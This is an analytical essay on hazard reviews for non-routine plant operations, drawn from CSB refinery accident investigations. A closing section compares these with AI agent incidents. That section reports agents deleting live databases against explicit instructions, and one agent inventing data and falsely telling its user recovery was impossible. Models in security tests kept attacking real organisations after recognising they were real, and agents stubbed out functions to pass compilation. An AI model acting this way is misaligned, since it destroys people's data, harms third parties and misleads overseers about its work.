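At the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, two operators died on 20 September 2022 while emptying a drum that normally held fuel gas on its way to the refinery's furnaces. According to the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the refinery had no procedure for responding to a high liquid level in the drum.

The trouble had begun the previous evening, when water overflowed into a stream of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to gasoline. By morning the disturbance had broken a small drain line and forced one unit to shut down. The crude oil tower upstream kept running, but its pressure repeatedly rose high enough to open relief valves. That evening, a control-room operator sent excess naphtha to another tower, which was being bypassed. The tower filled and overflowed into the fuel gas drum.

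The naphtha reached the drum at about 6:09 p.m. The control-room operator told the crew outside to "just drain it as fast as you guys can". They opened drains to the flare system and to a sewer built for oily water. Two of them, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, then opened small valves that released liquid onto the ground. Finally, they removed the cover plate from a maintenance valve and opened the valve. The vapour caught fire at 6:46.

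More than 18,700 barrels a day were flowing toward the drum, but the drain to the flare could carry only an estimated 9,800. BP estimated that the sewer drain could take another 15,600 barrels a day if fully open, but an operator recalled opening it only two or three turns. The reliable remedy was to stop the inflow, but the crew at the drum did not know where the liquid was coming from.

The workers also had misleading information. The liquid in this drum was usually a non-flammable mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas, and others on the crew believed they were draining that mixture again. Opening a valve beside one of the level gauges made that gauge's reading fall to zero, so the drum seemed to be emptying when it was still full.

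The refinery's 2019 hazard study of the unit considered what would happen if nobody drained the drum, but only when the drum contained water and amine. The team did not examine how operators would drain the drum or what they should do if it filled with naphtha. Yet naphtha had overflowed into the same drum that year, so a reviewer could have found the scenario in the refinery's history.

The refinery had a policy for abnormal situations, but the CSB found the policy's definition too narrow, partly because a situation with its own procedure did not count as abnormal. The refinery had one procedure for shutting down the damaged unit and another for bypassing the second tower, but none for running the crude tower for hours with both in effect. A reviewer therefore needs to examine approved conditions in combination as well as individually.

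### Would following the procedure have been enough?

BP's own investigators emphasised that the Texas City explosion would not have happened if the crew had followed the procedure. They were probably right, because an operator who filled the tower to 50%, left the level control in automatic and sent liquid to storage would have been very unlikely to overfill it.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticized management for not treating the procedure as binding. Managers had accepted departures from it in earlier startups and failed to enforce their own management-of-change (MOC) policy. The procedure's text even described it as a "guide", although OSHA's rule makes operating procedures mandatory. Citing a 2000 book by Andrew Hopkins, the investigators also noted that the psychologist James Reason called some departures "necessary violations", because workers cannot get the job done without them.

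It is less clear whether the violations at Texas City were necessary. One of 19 startups stayed within both limits, so compliance was possible, but one success is little evidence that crews could do it reliably. The operators were responding to a real problem, the level swings. Nobody had given them a better way to handle it, and management apparently never looked for one, though it could have considered different controls or a slower feed.

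BP's argument also leaves out why crews departed from the procedure. If the refinery had simply ordered them to follow it, they would have faced the same swings and the same risk to the furnace. Some would probably have gone back to the old method and hidden it more carefully.

At Torrance, the precipitator exploded even though the crew kept the steam flow at almost four times the minimum in an approved exception to the site's isolation rules. The general rules did not allow workers to rely on that type of valve when opening equipment, and ExxonMobil had no Variance for doing so at the expander's outlet. The CSB concludes that under those rules the crew could not have opened the joint with the unit on standby. Following the general rules would therefore have prevented the explosion.

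The Toledo accident followed a similar pattern. The refinery's general procedure for draining equipment included the words "never drain material to the ground". Following that instruction would have prevented the release that killed the two men, though naphtha would still have reached the furnaces. The same procedure also required the crew to identify the material, isolate the equipment and obtain permission, which would have been hard to do while a drum was overflowing.

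These cases suggest that a simple prohibition can remain useful when a detailed sequence no longer fits the work. The rule "Never drain to the ground" applies wherever the liquid came from. The right minimum steam flow, however, depends on the column pressure and the state of a valve, so a written figure of 2,000 pounds an hour can become wrong when either changes. Reviewers should be slow to accept exceptions to prohibitions and should ask what each number in a sequence depends on.

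### What a reviewer can require, and what it costs

For an operation the plant has done before, the reviewer can compare the procedure with the records of past runs. This need not take long. The level had gone off the gauge in 14 of the 18 Texas City startups before the accident, so a reviewer who checked the records of two at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

The harder part comes after the comparison, when someone has to decide whether to repair the plant, rewrite the procedure or enforce it. Rewriting the procedure to match practice takes the least work, but it can be the worst choice. At Texas City, it would have made an unsafe filling level official. The records also don't show why people departed from the procedure, so the reviewer has to ask them, and they may not answer honestly if they expect punishment.

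Stop conditions are more useful for work with little history. A stop condition is a measurement or event, chosen in advance, at which the crew must halt or shut down. It should be based on the most direct measurement of the safeguard possible. For Torrance, the CSB suggests measuring the pressure difference between the reactor and the column instead of the steam flow, and the catalyst level instead of the valve's position. Either measurement could have revealed the missing protection before the explosion.

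Toledo shows why someone should choose the condition for stopping work beforehand. Employees had the authority to stop unsafe work, and some told investigators they felt able to use it. But from 6:50 that morning until the fire, the control system recorded 3,712 alarms, about five a minute. One control-room operator regarded the evening's trouble as a "normal upset". The night coordinator ordered the refinery shut down at 6:27 p.m. By then, smoke from the furnaces had made the decision easy, but the drum had already overflowed.

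After the accident, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure with specific conditions for shutting down the crude tower or putting it into circulation, a safer holding state. The CSB says these conditions would have been met before noon on the day of the fire. That is encouraging, though it is easy to write a condition that would have been met in time once you know how an accident developed. CSB's *Board Action Report* says the owner also introduced a stop-work procedure with examples of when to use it, including abnormal situations.

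A stop condition costs production, and shutting down has dangers of its own. ExxonMobil's worry about this was reasonable, given how many accidents happen during startup. Let *a* be the chance of an accident if the crew continues, *b* the chance of an equally costly one while shutting down and restarting, *C* the cost of lost production and *L* the cost of the accident. Stopping is cheaper on average when

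*a* > *b* + *C* ÷ *L*

The Toledo fire caused about $597 million in property damage and loss of use. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown would have cost $6 million and carried a one in 1,000 chance of a similar accident. It would have been worthwhile if the chance of the fire without it exceeded about 1.1%. Counting the two deaths would lower that threshold. Nobody could have estimated the chance of the fire accurately that evening, which is another reason to set the condition for shutting down earlier.

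A stop condition that is too strict will constantly interrupt the work, and crews will learn to get around it. The reviewer can test a proposed condition by counting how many past runs it would have stopped. A rule to halt whenever the level left the gauge would have stopped 15 of the 19 Texas City startups. Management would hardly have tolerated that for long, but the interruptions would have forced it to deal with the level swings.

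When the plan changes, the reviewer can require a new review before work continues. Skipping a step, changing the order of steps, reusing an old exception or discovering that a safeguard is missing should each trigger one. The CSB recommends that a team including a process engineer, a safety representative and an experienced operator review each proposed variance. If they disagree, the decision should go to a higher level of management, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*. At Torrance, such a review would have brought the operator's doubt about the steam to people who could have checked the figure.

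The delay can be short if few steps have changed. The team that reviewed the rebuilt Phillips plant covered about seven steps an hour. At that pace, five altered steps would take around 45 minutes, plus the time to gather the right people. Gathering them may be difficult at night, and a crew in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor. An exception can reduce the burden if it lists the conditions that make it safe and expires when any of them is false. If the 2012 Variance had required a catalyst plug on the closed valve, the leak would have shown the manager that the Variance did not apply.

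A review of this kind would have been little help at the Toledo drum, where only 37 minutes passed between the first naphtha and the fire. The crew needed a safe default worked out in advance, such as finding and stopping the inflow before draining, and draining only into a closed system. The refinery has since written draining procedures for the drum and installed an automatic drain to the flare. It has also limited the naphtha valve to about 10,000 barrels a day, close to what the old flare drain could carry. An alarm now sounds when two level gauges give different readings, a strong sign that the liquid is flammable. These changes cost money and limit how much naphtha operators can divert during an upset, but they reduce how much the next crew would have to improvise.

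## How many non-routine operations get reviewed, and how much the reviews find

Hazard reviews can fail to prevent an accident in three ways. Coverage fails when nobody reviews the operation, detection fails when the reviewers miss the scenario (the chain of events that leads to harm), and follow-through fails when the company does not fix what the reviewers found. Most of the published figures on coverage and detection come from Bridges's firm, which sells step reviews.

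### How many companies review these operations

Bridges and Marshall estimate that at "perhaps more than 80%" of older plants and new projects, nobody has analysed non-routine operations. They don't explain how they arrived at this figure. The closest thing to a source in their paper is an informal survey of more than 100 companies, most of which did not analyse their procedures for process hazards. They don't give the survey's date or the exact share.

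Later papers from Bridges's firm use the same number to mean other things. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017) applies it to PHAs that fall short of OSHA's interpretation of its own rule. Bridges and Bridges apply it to companies that analyse the equipment and add a general prompt such as "deviation during startup".

| Source | What about 80% describes |
|---|---|
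| Bridges and Marshall | Plants and projects where nobody analysed non-routine operations |
| Tew and Bridges | PHAs that do not comply with OSHA's interpretation |
| Bridges and Bridges | Companies that analyse equipment and add a general prompt |

A company that adds a prompt has done some analysis, even if it is poor, so it should not be counted with companies that have done none. The figure is better read as a claim that most companies do not do step reviews than as a measurement. The CSB also quotes the figure in a 2022 accident report but attributes it to Bridges and Marshall's paper, so the report is not independent support.

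Before the Ashland heater explosion of 1993, the PHA had covered only normal running. According to the Kentucky citation, it left out startup after a turnaround, normal shutdown, emergency shutdown and emergency operations. A team reviewing the procedure for relighting the heater would have had to ask what happens if someone lights the burner without checking the firebox for gas, and would easily have seen that the gas could explode.

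Many plants have no legal duty to do a PHA. Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, analysed 68 completed CSB investigations and found that only 28 involved processes covered by OSHA's process safety rule. For the other 40, that rule did not require a study of either normal operation or startup.

Counting the companies that do reviews also overstates how many individual jobs get one. A company may analyse its main startup procedure but not the work its crews do when they unplug pipes, change over pumps and look for faults. At the Williams plant in Geismar in 2013, a supervisor was trying to find out why the flow of hot water had dropped. The company had no procedure for that work, so a policy of reviewing every written procedure would not have covered it.

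### Covered on paper at Superior

The refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had a PHA that was supposed to cover shutdown. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) describes how air reached the hydrocarbon side of the FCC unit on 26 April 2018, while operators were shutting the unit down for a turnaround. The Torrance accident involved the same type of unit, but there hydrocarbons from the reactor reached the air side.

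Two vessels downstream exploded, and flying metal punctured a tank of hot asphalt, which later caught fire. Thirty-six workers sought medical attention and the city evacuated 2,507 residents.

The refinery had studied the unit five times. The first team, in 1995, included four current operators, a former operator and a process engineer. It mainly studied steady running, but also considered some startup, standby and emergency shutdown conditions that posed additional hazards. Later teams updated that study in 2000, 2005 and 2011. In 2016 a new team started over and reported that startup and shutdown "were implicitly studied".

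The 1995 team had recorded that air could flow backwards from the regenerator into the reactor, which is how the 2018 accident began. But the team considered this backflow only during normal operation, when the valves between the two vessels are open and can close automatically to stop it. During a shutdown the valves are already closed, and in 2018 air got past them. An alarm for a low catalyst level in the reactor also helps little when operators have emptied the reactor on purpose. The 2016 team added no scenario relevant to the accident.

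The refinery's policy required a PHA to document the hazards of "all modes of operation", but did not explain how a team should do this. OSHA later cited the refinery for failing to address shutdown hazards adequately. Anyone judging a study that claims to cover all modes can check whether a few of the safeguards in its worksheets would work during a shutdown. The automatic valves at Superior would have failed this check.

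It is less clear whether a step-by-step review by the refinery's own staff would have found the danger. In earlier shutdowns, operators had vented part of the system to the atmosphere, which probably let out some of the stray oxygen. In 2018 the refinery sent those gases to the flare instead, to prepare for new EPA requirements. According to the CSB's report, the staff knew so little about oxygen buildup that they might have missed the risk even in a formal review of the change. But the same report also says that a multidisciplinary team analysing the shutdown procedure could have identified the danger of air and hydrocarbons mixing.

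Both statements can be true if the team included someone who knew this type of unit well. Honeywell UOP, which designed the unit in 1960, had not taken part in any of the five studies. The refinery had UOP's operating manual, and in or after 2016 it received an updated edition with guidance on preventing air and hydrocarbons from flowing the wrong way. The CSB found no evidence that anyone had used the manual to check the procedures, or that anyone outside the operations department had reviewed the key safety steps of the shutdown in at least 25 years.

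The general reason, according to Baybutt (2003) in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, is that a PHA lets a team apply the knowledge it already has but does not supply knowledge of a failure that nobody in the room has heard of. Guide words prompt questions that the team must still know enough to answer. One remedy is a list of known accident scenarios for a given type of unit. American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers, a refiners' trade association, produced one for these units in 2021, three years after the explosion.

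### A hazard found at Geismar and left in place

The Geismar reviewers found the hazard seven years before the accident. The plant had two heat exchangers that used hot water to boil propane for a distillation column. Originally both ran together, and a relief valve on top of the column protected them from high pressure. In 2001 Williams added valves so that workers could clean one exchanger while the other ran. Closing these valves also cut off the idle exchanger from the relief valve, so any propane that leaked in could burst the exchanger when heated.

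CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces this hazard through twelve years of reviews.

| Year | Review | What the reviewers concluded | What Williams did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | MOC for the new valves | No need to lock valves open, and no PHA needed | Ran the unit with the valves before starting the MOC |
| 2001 | PHA | Closing the valves by mistake would cause a minor upset | The team asked only for an updated drawing |
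| 2006 | PHA | The exchangers might lack protection from high pressure | Locked a valve open on the running exchanger only |
| 2008 | Outside study of relief valves | The exchangers lacked protection if heated while shut in | Took no separate action, relying on the 2006 recommendation |
| 2011 | PHA | Valves on both exchangers were locked open, and a rupture was "improbable" | The team asked only for an updated drawing |

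The 2006 team recommended locking open at least one valve on each exchanger. The study leader wrongly believed that both exchangers ran at the same time, but one was usually idle. Locking open a valve on the idle exchanger would have left that exchanger full of propane, which was unusual practice. According to the CSB, this probably contributed to the decision to lock open a valve only on the running exchanger. Williams marked the recommendation complete in January 2010.

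The 2011 team trusted that record and did not inspect the valves. In May 2012 the engineering records coordinator noticed that only the running exchanger had a locked valve, reported this by email and noted it on the drawing. The drawing now matched the plant, and managers approved the 2011 recommendation as complete, although the idle exchanger still had no protection. On 13 June 2013 that exchanger burst about three minutes after someone opened the hot water valves.

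A separate relief valve on each exchanger would have been harder to install incorrectly and more reliable once installed. The CSB quotes industry figures showing that a relief valve has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, compared with 1 in 10 for a valve locked open. Williams fitted relief valves to both exchangers after the accident.

According to Baybutt, after a team identifies a scenario, the team must think it serious enough to make a recommendation, managers must agree, and someone must schedule and do the work. At Geismar all of this happened, but the work was only half done. Someone must therefore also check the equipment against the original concern before closing the action. The CSB makes the same point, and this may be the quickest check for a reviewer, since looking at two valves takes a few minutes.

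Geismar also complicates the case for step reviews, because the 2006 team found the hazard without one. They asked whether the equipment had enough protection from high pressure. This worked because the hazard was a permanent feature of the equipment, which let operators cut off an exchanger from its relief valve. A step review is more useful when the danger depends on the order or timing of actions.

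### The claim that equipment studies find 5 to 10%

Bridges and Marshall say that the usual studies find only about 5% to 10% of the accident scenarios that can occur during startup, shutdown and online maintenance, but they present no data for this. In the same abstract they say that PHAs miss "perhaps 70%" of these scenarios, which would mean the PHAs find about 30%. They may have confused the 70% with their estimate that 70% of major accidents happen during non-routine operations.

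The claim that a study found 5% of the scenarios also depends on knowing how many there were. If Bridges's firm uses its own step reviews as the full list, the figure compares two of the firm's methods. The total then leaves out any scenario that both methods miss, which makes both look better than they are.

Accident reports show how PHAs fail, but they can't be used to work out how often, because they only provide examples from accidents. *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses* (Kaszniak, 2010) draws on CSB investigations to show how poorly applied PHAs leave hazards "undetected or unappreciated". The cases in this report include both kinds. At Superior, the teams did not detect that air could flow backwards during a shutdown. At Geismar, the 2001 team considered the closed valves but did not appreciate that they could lead to a rupture. The Texas City teams similarly considered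 an overfilled tower but did not follow the consequences through to the drum.

Baybutt examined 80 accidents, including the 68 CSB cases, and found deficiencies in every PHA that a company had done. The deficiencies included accidents the PHAs had missed, and safeguards that were too general or relied on procedures. Non-routine operations were an issue in just over 60% of the CSB cases.

A failure rate of 100% is close to what one would expect from a sample made up entirely of accidents, because the sample excludes any accident that a PHA prevented. Suppose a plant has 100 dangerous scenarios, and its PHA team finds 85, all of which the company fixes completely. Any later accident must come from the other 15, so an investigator would find that the PHA had missed it, even though the team had found 85% of the dangerous scenarios.

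Hindsight also makes the teams look worse. Baybutt points out that a fact that seems obvious after an accident may have been buried in thousands of pages when the team met. One industry guidebook has a 46-page checklist of questions, and he considers it impractical to apply the whole list throughout a study. He concludes that an accident does not in itself prove that the PHA should have identified it. His argument is sound, although he had some reason to defend the teams, since he is a consultant and was writing partly about lawsuits against companies whose PHAs had missed an accident.

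Hindsight is a weaker objection at Geismar. The CSB says that an effective process hazard analysis in 2001 should have identified the danger of high pressure in the exchangers. The 2006 team and the outside engineer in 2008 both identified it before anyone was hurt, which is good evidence that a competent team could have done so in 2001.

### What step reviews cost and what they produce

Bridges led the most fully described step review, at the rebuilt Phillips plant in Pasadena. The team spent three and a half weeks on about 200 sections of equipment, then two and a half weeks on procedures. Applying seven guide words to each of the 700 steps gives 4,900 prompts in 100 hours of meetings, or about 73 seconds each.

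The real pace was probably less hectic, because some guide words make no sense for some actions and the team could pass over those quickly. For example, an operator cannot open a valve "more" if it can only be fully open or shut. But Baybutt lists fatigue and boredom among the reasons teams miss accidents, and it would be hard to stay attentive through two and a half weeks of this work.

According to Bridges and Bridges, the Phillips team recommended about 15% more automatic protective systems solely for startup, shutdown and online maintenance, and found that 7% of the relief valves were too small for accidents that could occur only during startup. Bridges and Marshall put that share at 3% to 6% across the industry, based on what they say were thousands of PHAs. This is some of the better evidence for step reviews because an engineer can check by calculation whether a relief valve is too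 small, but neither paper includes the calculations.

Phillips also had to commission a human reliability analysis, a study that estimates the probability of errors in a task. It covered only the settling-leg work that had led to the 1989 disaster. The analysts concluded that if the plant maintained three layers of protection, the chance of a similar accident during this job was lower than the risk of dying while driving to work. They made no new recommendations, which Bridges and Marshall take as confirming the step review.

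This result is weak evidence about the other procedures. Everyone at the plant had been thinking about that job since the disaster, so the step-review team was less likely to get it wrong than any other.

Bridges and Bridges give figures for three more recent studies in Saudi Arabia, all from 2019 and all by their own firm.

| Plant | Share of meeting time spent on procedures | Share of safety recommendations from procedures | Claimed share of total risk reduction |
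|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene plant, Jubail | 26% (5 of 19 days) | 37% (42 of 115) | 80% |
| Large olefins unit, Jubail | About 25% | 46% (130 of 282) | 70% to 80% |
| Formaldehyde plant, Chemanol | About 25% | Not given | 50% |

At the ethylene plant, the team produced about eight safety recommendations a day while reviewing procedures and about five a day while reviewing equipment. The equipment review came first, so the team could already have found any hazard that both methods could reveal. The higher rate during the procedure review therefore suggests that it added a good deal, although by then the team also knew the plant's hazards well and could work faster.

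The recommendations varied greatly in importance. Many of the 42 only corrected the order or wording of steps, while 14 called for new or stronger protection against high-risk consequences. The claimed shares of risk reduction are meant to reflect these differences, but they are the firm's own estimates, and the paper does not show how the firm made them. The paper also says that recommendations from procedure reviews often reduce risk five times as much as those from reviews of normal running. None of the three cases reaches that ratio, which would require procedure reviews to account for 83% of the total reduction. At 80% the ratio is four to one, and at 50% the two are equal.

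This evidence involves only the firm and its clients, who had already decided to pay for the reviews. Bridges and Bridges also don't report how many recommendations the plants carried out, or whether any review found little of value. Even so, if a step review takes only a quarter of the meeting time and finds even a few of the dangers described in these papers, it is easy to justify at a plant where a startup could kill people.

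Consultants disagree about how best to review non-routine work. In his 2016 study, Baybutt recommends requiring a job safety analysis for every non-routine operation, but Bridges and Marshall say such an analysis usually misses process hazards. A plant could reconcile the two views by using the quick analysis for every job and adding a step review for dangerous ones. However, a manager who did only the job safety analysis could believe the operation had had a proper hazard review.

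### A rough overall figure

Coverage and detection can be combined in a simple estimate. Let *c* be the share of sites that do step reviews, *s* the share of non-routine scenarios those sites find, and *e* the share found at sites that study only the equipment. If every site has the same number of scenarios, the overall share found is

*cs* + (1 − *c*)*e*

Suppose that 20% of sites do step reviews and find 85% of the scenarios, while the rest find 7.5%, the middle of the range that Bridges and Marshall give. On average, sites would then find 23% of the scenarios (0.17 + 0.06). The 85% is an assumption, because Bridges and Marshall say that step reviews can find "the great majority" of scenarios but give no figure.

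| Sites doing step reviews | Found by step reviews | Found by equipment studies alone | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 7.5% | 23% |
| 20% | 50% | 7.5% | 16% |
| 20% | 85% | 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 85% | 7.5% | 46% |

The overall figure could easily be 16% or 41%, so 23% is too uncertain to quote as a finding. But under different assumptions, getting more sites to start step reviews still helps more than perfecting the method, as long as few sites do them. Starting from the first row, improving step reviews so that they find 95% instead of 85% adds only two percentage points, while extending ordinary step reviews to another tenth of all sites adds about eight. Even if equipment studies find 30%, that extension adds more than five points.

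If companies properly fix three-quarters of the scenarios they find, the figure falls again, from 23% found to 17% fixed. A company that already does good step reviews but leaves recommendations unfinished would gain more from checking that those recommendations are carried out than from holding another study.

These figures are averages across sites, so they don't give a particular review's chance of success. In the first example, the average is 23%, but the reviews at any one site find either 85% or 7.5%. Someone judging a review can tell which group the site belongs to by asking to see the worksheets for the startup procedure.

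### How someone could measure detection

Baybutt wrote in 2003 that the literature had paid little attention to how well PHAs identify accidents. Neither Bridges and Marshall nor Bridges and Bridges report a controlled test of step reviews, in which separate teams review the same procedure independently. The overlap between two teams' findings can be used to estimate the total number of scenarios, so such a test would not need a complete list of them.

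Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found about half of all the scenarios, there are about 100, and the first team found about 40% of them. In general, the estimated total is the two teams' counts multiplied together, then divided by the number of scenarios on both lists.

The estimate will usually overstate the share of scenarios the teams found. Both teams will find the scenarios that are easy to spot, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Two teams from the same site may also have the same gaps in knowledge. At Superior, two teams of refinery staff might both have missed the oxygen and concluded from their close agreement that they had found nearly everything. One team should therefore come from outside the site and include someone who knows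 the technology.

A plant could try this on a single procedure. At the Phillips pace of seven steps an hour, a procedure with 70 steps would take each team about ten hours. Even if the estimate were rough, the plant would have a list of scenarios that one of its teams had missed.

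## AI agents on one-off tasks compared with plant startups and maintenance

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task with software tools, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. It might repair a program, tidy a folder or move a database. Each use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email, is a tool call. Many of these tasks resemble the novel operations that are hardest to review at a plant, because nobody has done that exact job on that system and there are no written steps until the agent proposes some.

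### Four tasks that went wrong

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes to the code, but the agent deleted his live company database. According to SFist (2025), it had also disregarded a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a second-hand account, says Lemkin told the agent 11 times not to change anything and that more than 1,200 records were lost.

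On this account, the fault was that the agent did not follow instructions. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but its messages are poor evidence, since it had also made up data and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback covering database changes. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back.

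Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested another explanation, that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. They rebuilt the task offline in two versions that differed only in which database the program's routine tests used. One version used the production database (the live one customers depend on), and the other used a temporary one. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it.

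An agent running a routine test may not recognise that it is breaking a freeze. If the test erases live data, the fault lies mainly in the starting state. The researchers did not have Replit's logs, so the experiment can't establish what happened there, but it does show that a shared database is enough to cause the accident.

A false description of the starting state also explains most of what went wrong in security tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environment.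 The models came across real systems, treated them as part of the exercise and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its next action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, since the incidents were isolated and nobody gave the three models the same test.

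The models were in a similar position to the PEMEX workers who opened a live pipe believing that all the equipment was empty. Trying to load a public website from one of the test machines would probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live or reading the records more thoroughly could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely. The earliest breach dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

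A connection test can also miss a flaw that nobody knows about. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through such a flaw. A check of the starting state would have shown that environment to be properly closed.

Two other cases from 2026 involved simpler mistakes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it was changing, having confused it with the test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Later that year William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked an agent to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, the agent had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, which he recovered from Dropbox (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue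 Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*).

| Task | What people assumed | What the agent did | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an application (Replit) | Instructions would protect the live database during a freeze. | Deleted the database | A departure from instructions, and probably a starting state in which tests used live data |
| Security exercises (Anthropic) | The machines were offline. | Broke into three real organisations | Starting state, and a trusted safeguard (isolation) that was missing |
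| Change a database (Opus 5) | The agent was working on the test copy. | Destroyed the live database | Starting state, and a backup that only partly worked |
| Renumber pages (Baude) | The agent would change only page numbers. | Deleted a syllabus and notes | A step nobody foresaw |

The press favours strange accidents, so four cases can't show which fault is most common. Wang and colleagues collected 253 reported incidents and studied 72 that had caused real harm. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. According to HeadTopics' summary of the study, *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト 主要5モデルのミス再発率は最大3割*, the agent acted on the wrong target in 23 of the 72 and took a consequential action without confirmation or a limit in 21. The accidents at PEMEX and Olin also involved acting on the wrong target.

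News accounts of these incidents need checking. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 records against better sources, and found two that the sources contradicted. One of the two concerned the loss of a finished season of a Swedish television show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a newspaper's claim that an AI agent had deleted it, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor". The backup had also failed, and the producers had to re-edit the season from raw footage.

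### Half a million lines in eleven days

In one large task that went well, AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising up to 64 agents at a time as they translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents' work cost around $165,000 at list prices.

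The job had no written procedure, so Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how each pattern in the old language should look in the new one, and had the result written up as a guide. Other agents reviewed the guide, and he read it himself. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One agent wrote each piece of code, and two others checked it for faults, seeing only the change and not the first agent's reasoning.

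About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a workspace began to undo each other's unsaved work, a serious problem that could not have occurred in the small trial. Sumner stopped them and banned the commands responsible. Later the agents took an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace difficult functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He watched the work on most of the 11 days, and whenever something went wrong he changed the process as well as the faulty code.

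Bun also had an unusually good check that did not depend on the agents. Its existing tests were written in a third language, so they ran on the new version without translation. On one platform they made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner waited until every test passed on all six platforms and confirmed that none were skipped. He then adopted the new code for development but held back the official release, a hold point at which people could still find faults before they did much harm.

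Even so, 19 known faults got through, all since repaired. Some show how a rehearsal can differ from real use. In one, a line of code ran in the version developers use for testing but was missing from the version users receive. In another, an agent had left a temporary number in place, which cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, low enough for real projects to reach.

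Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the agents he used, so he had reason to present the project well. Part of his account has outside support, since Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his own machine. A single success doesn't show how often such projects fail, and people seldom write at this length about attempts they abandoned. Sumner's account is more useful as a list of precautions, several of which were missing in the four cases above.

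### Rates per task and irreversible actions

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a count of the tasks they came from. Wang and colleagues have 253 reports but no count of tasks. Anthropic's review of its security tests found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But those runs tested hacking ability with some of the usual protections turned off, so the rate is little guide to ordinary work such as renumbering pages. Anthropic also does not say how many of the runs used machines with the faulty connection, and the rate among those could be much higher.

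The replication study measures only the chance of a mistake when the hazard is already there. In rebuilt incidents, agents using five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. When the researchers removed only the hazard, the figure was at most 1%. The incident rate per task is *h* × *m*, where *h* is the share of real tasks that contain such a hazard and *m* is the chance that the agent makes the mistake when the hazard is present. If one task in 1,000 had such a hazard, an invented figure, there would be about one incident per 3,000 to 5,600 tasks. None of these sources gives a measured value for *h*.

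Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 attempts. They counted an attempt as reproduced if harm occurred in any of its sessions, so the figure is not a failure rate per session. According to HeadTopics, when the five models did not repeat an incident, the team also tried older or weaker models or adjusted the rebuilt environment.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The share that seemed to involve a person was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, where a reviewer would want the most supervision.

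A Claude model classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figures are also for single calls, not whole tasks. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and they were spread evenly, the chance of at least one in a task of *n* calls would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ, or 15% for 20 calls and 55% for 100. Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so most long tasks would have a lower chance and a few would make them routinely.

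Whether an action can be reversed also depends on preparation, which often isn't visible in a single tool call. Deleting a database is easy to reverse if someone tested the backup that morning, but permanent if the backup has been failing for months.

### Reviewing a plan to move a customer database

Suppose an online shop wants to move its customer database from an old server to a new one. An agent proposes six steps:

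1. Make the website read-only, so that customers can browse but not order.
2. Copy the old database to the new server.
3. Check that the two databases match.
4. Connect the website to the new database.
5. Allow orders again.
6. Delete the old database.

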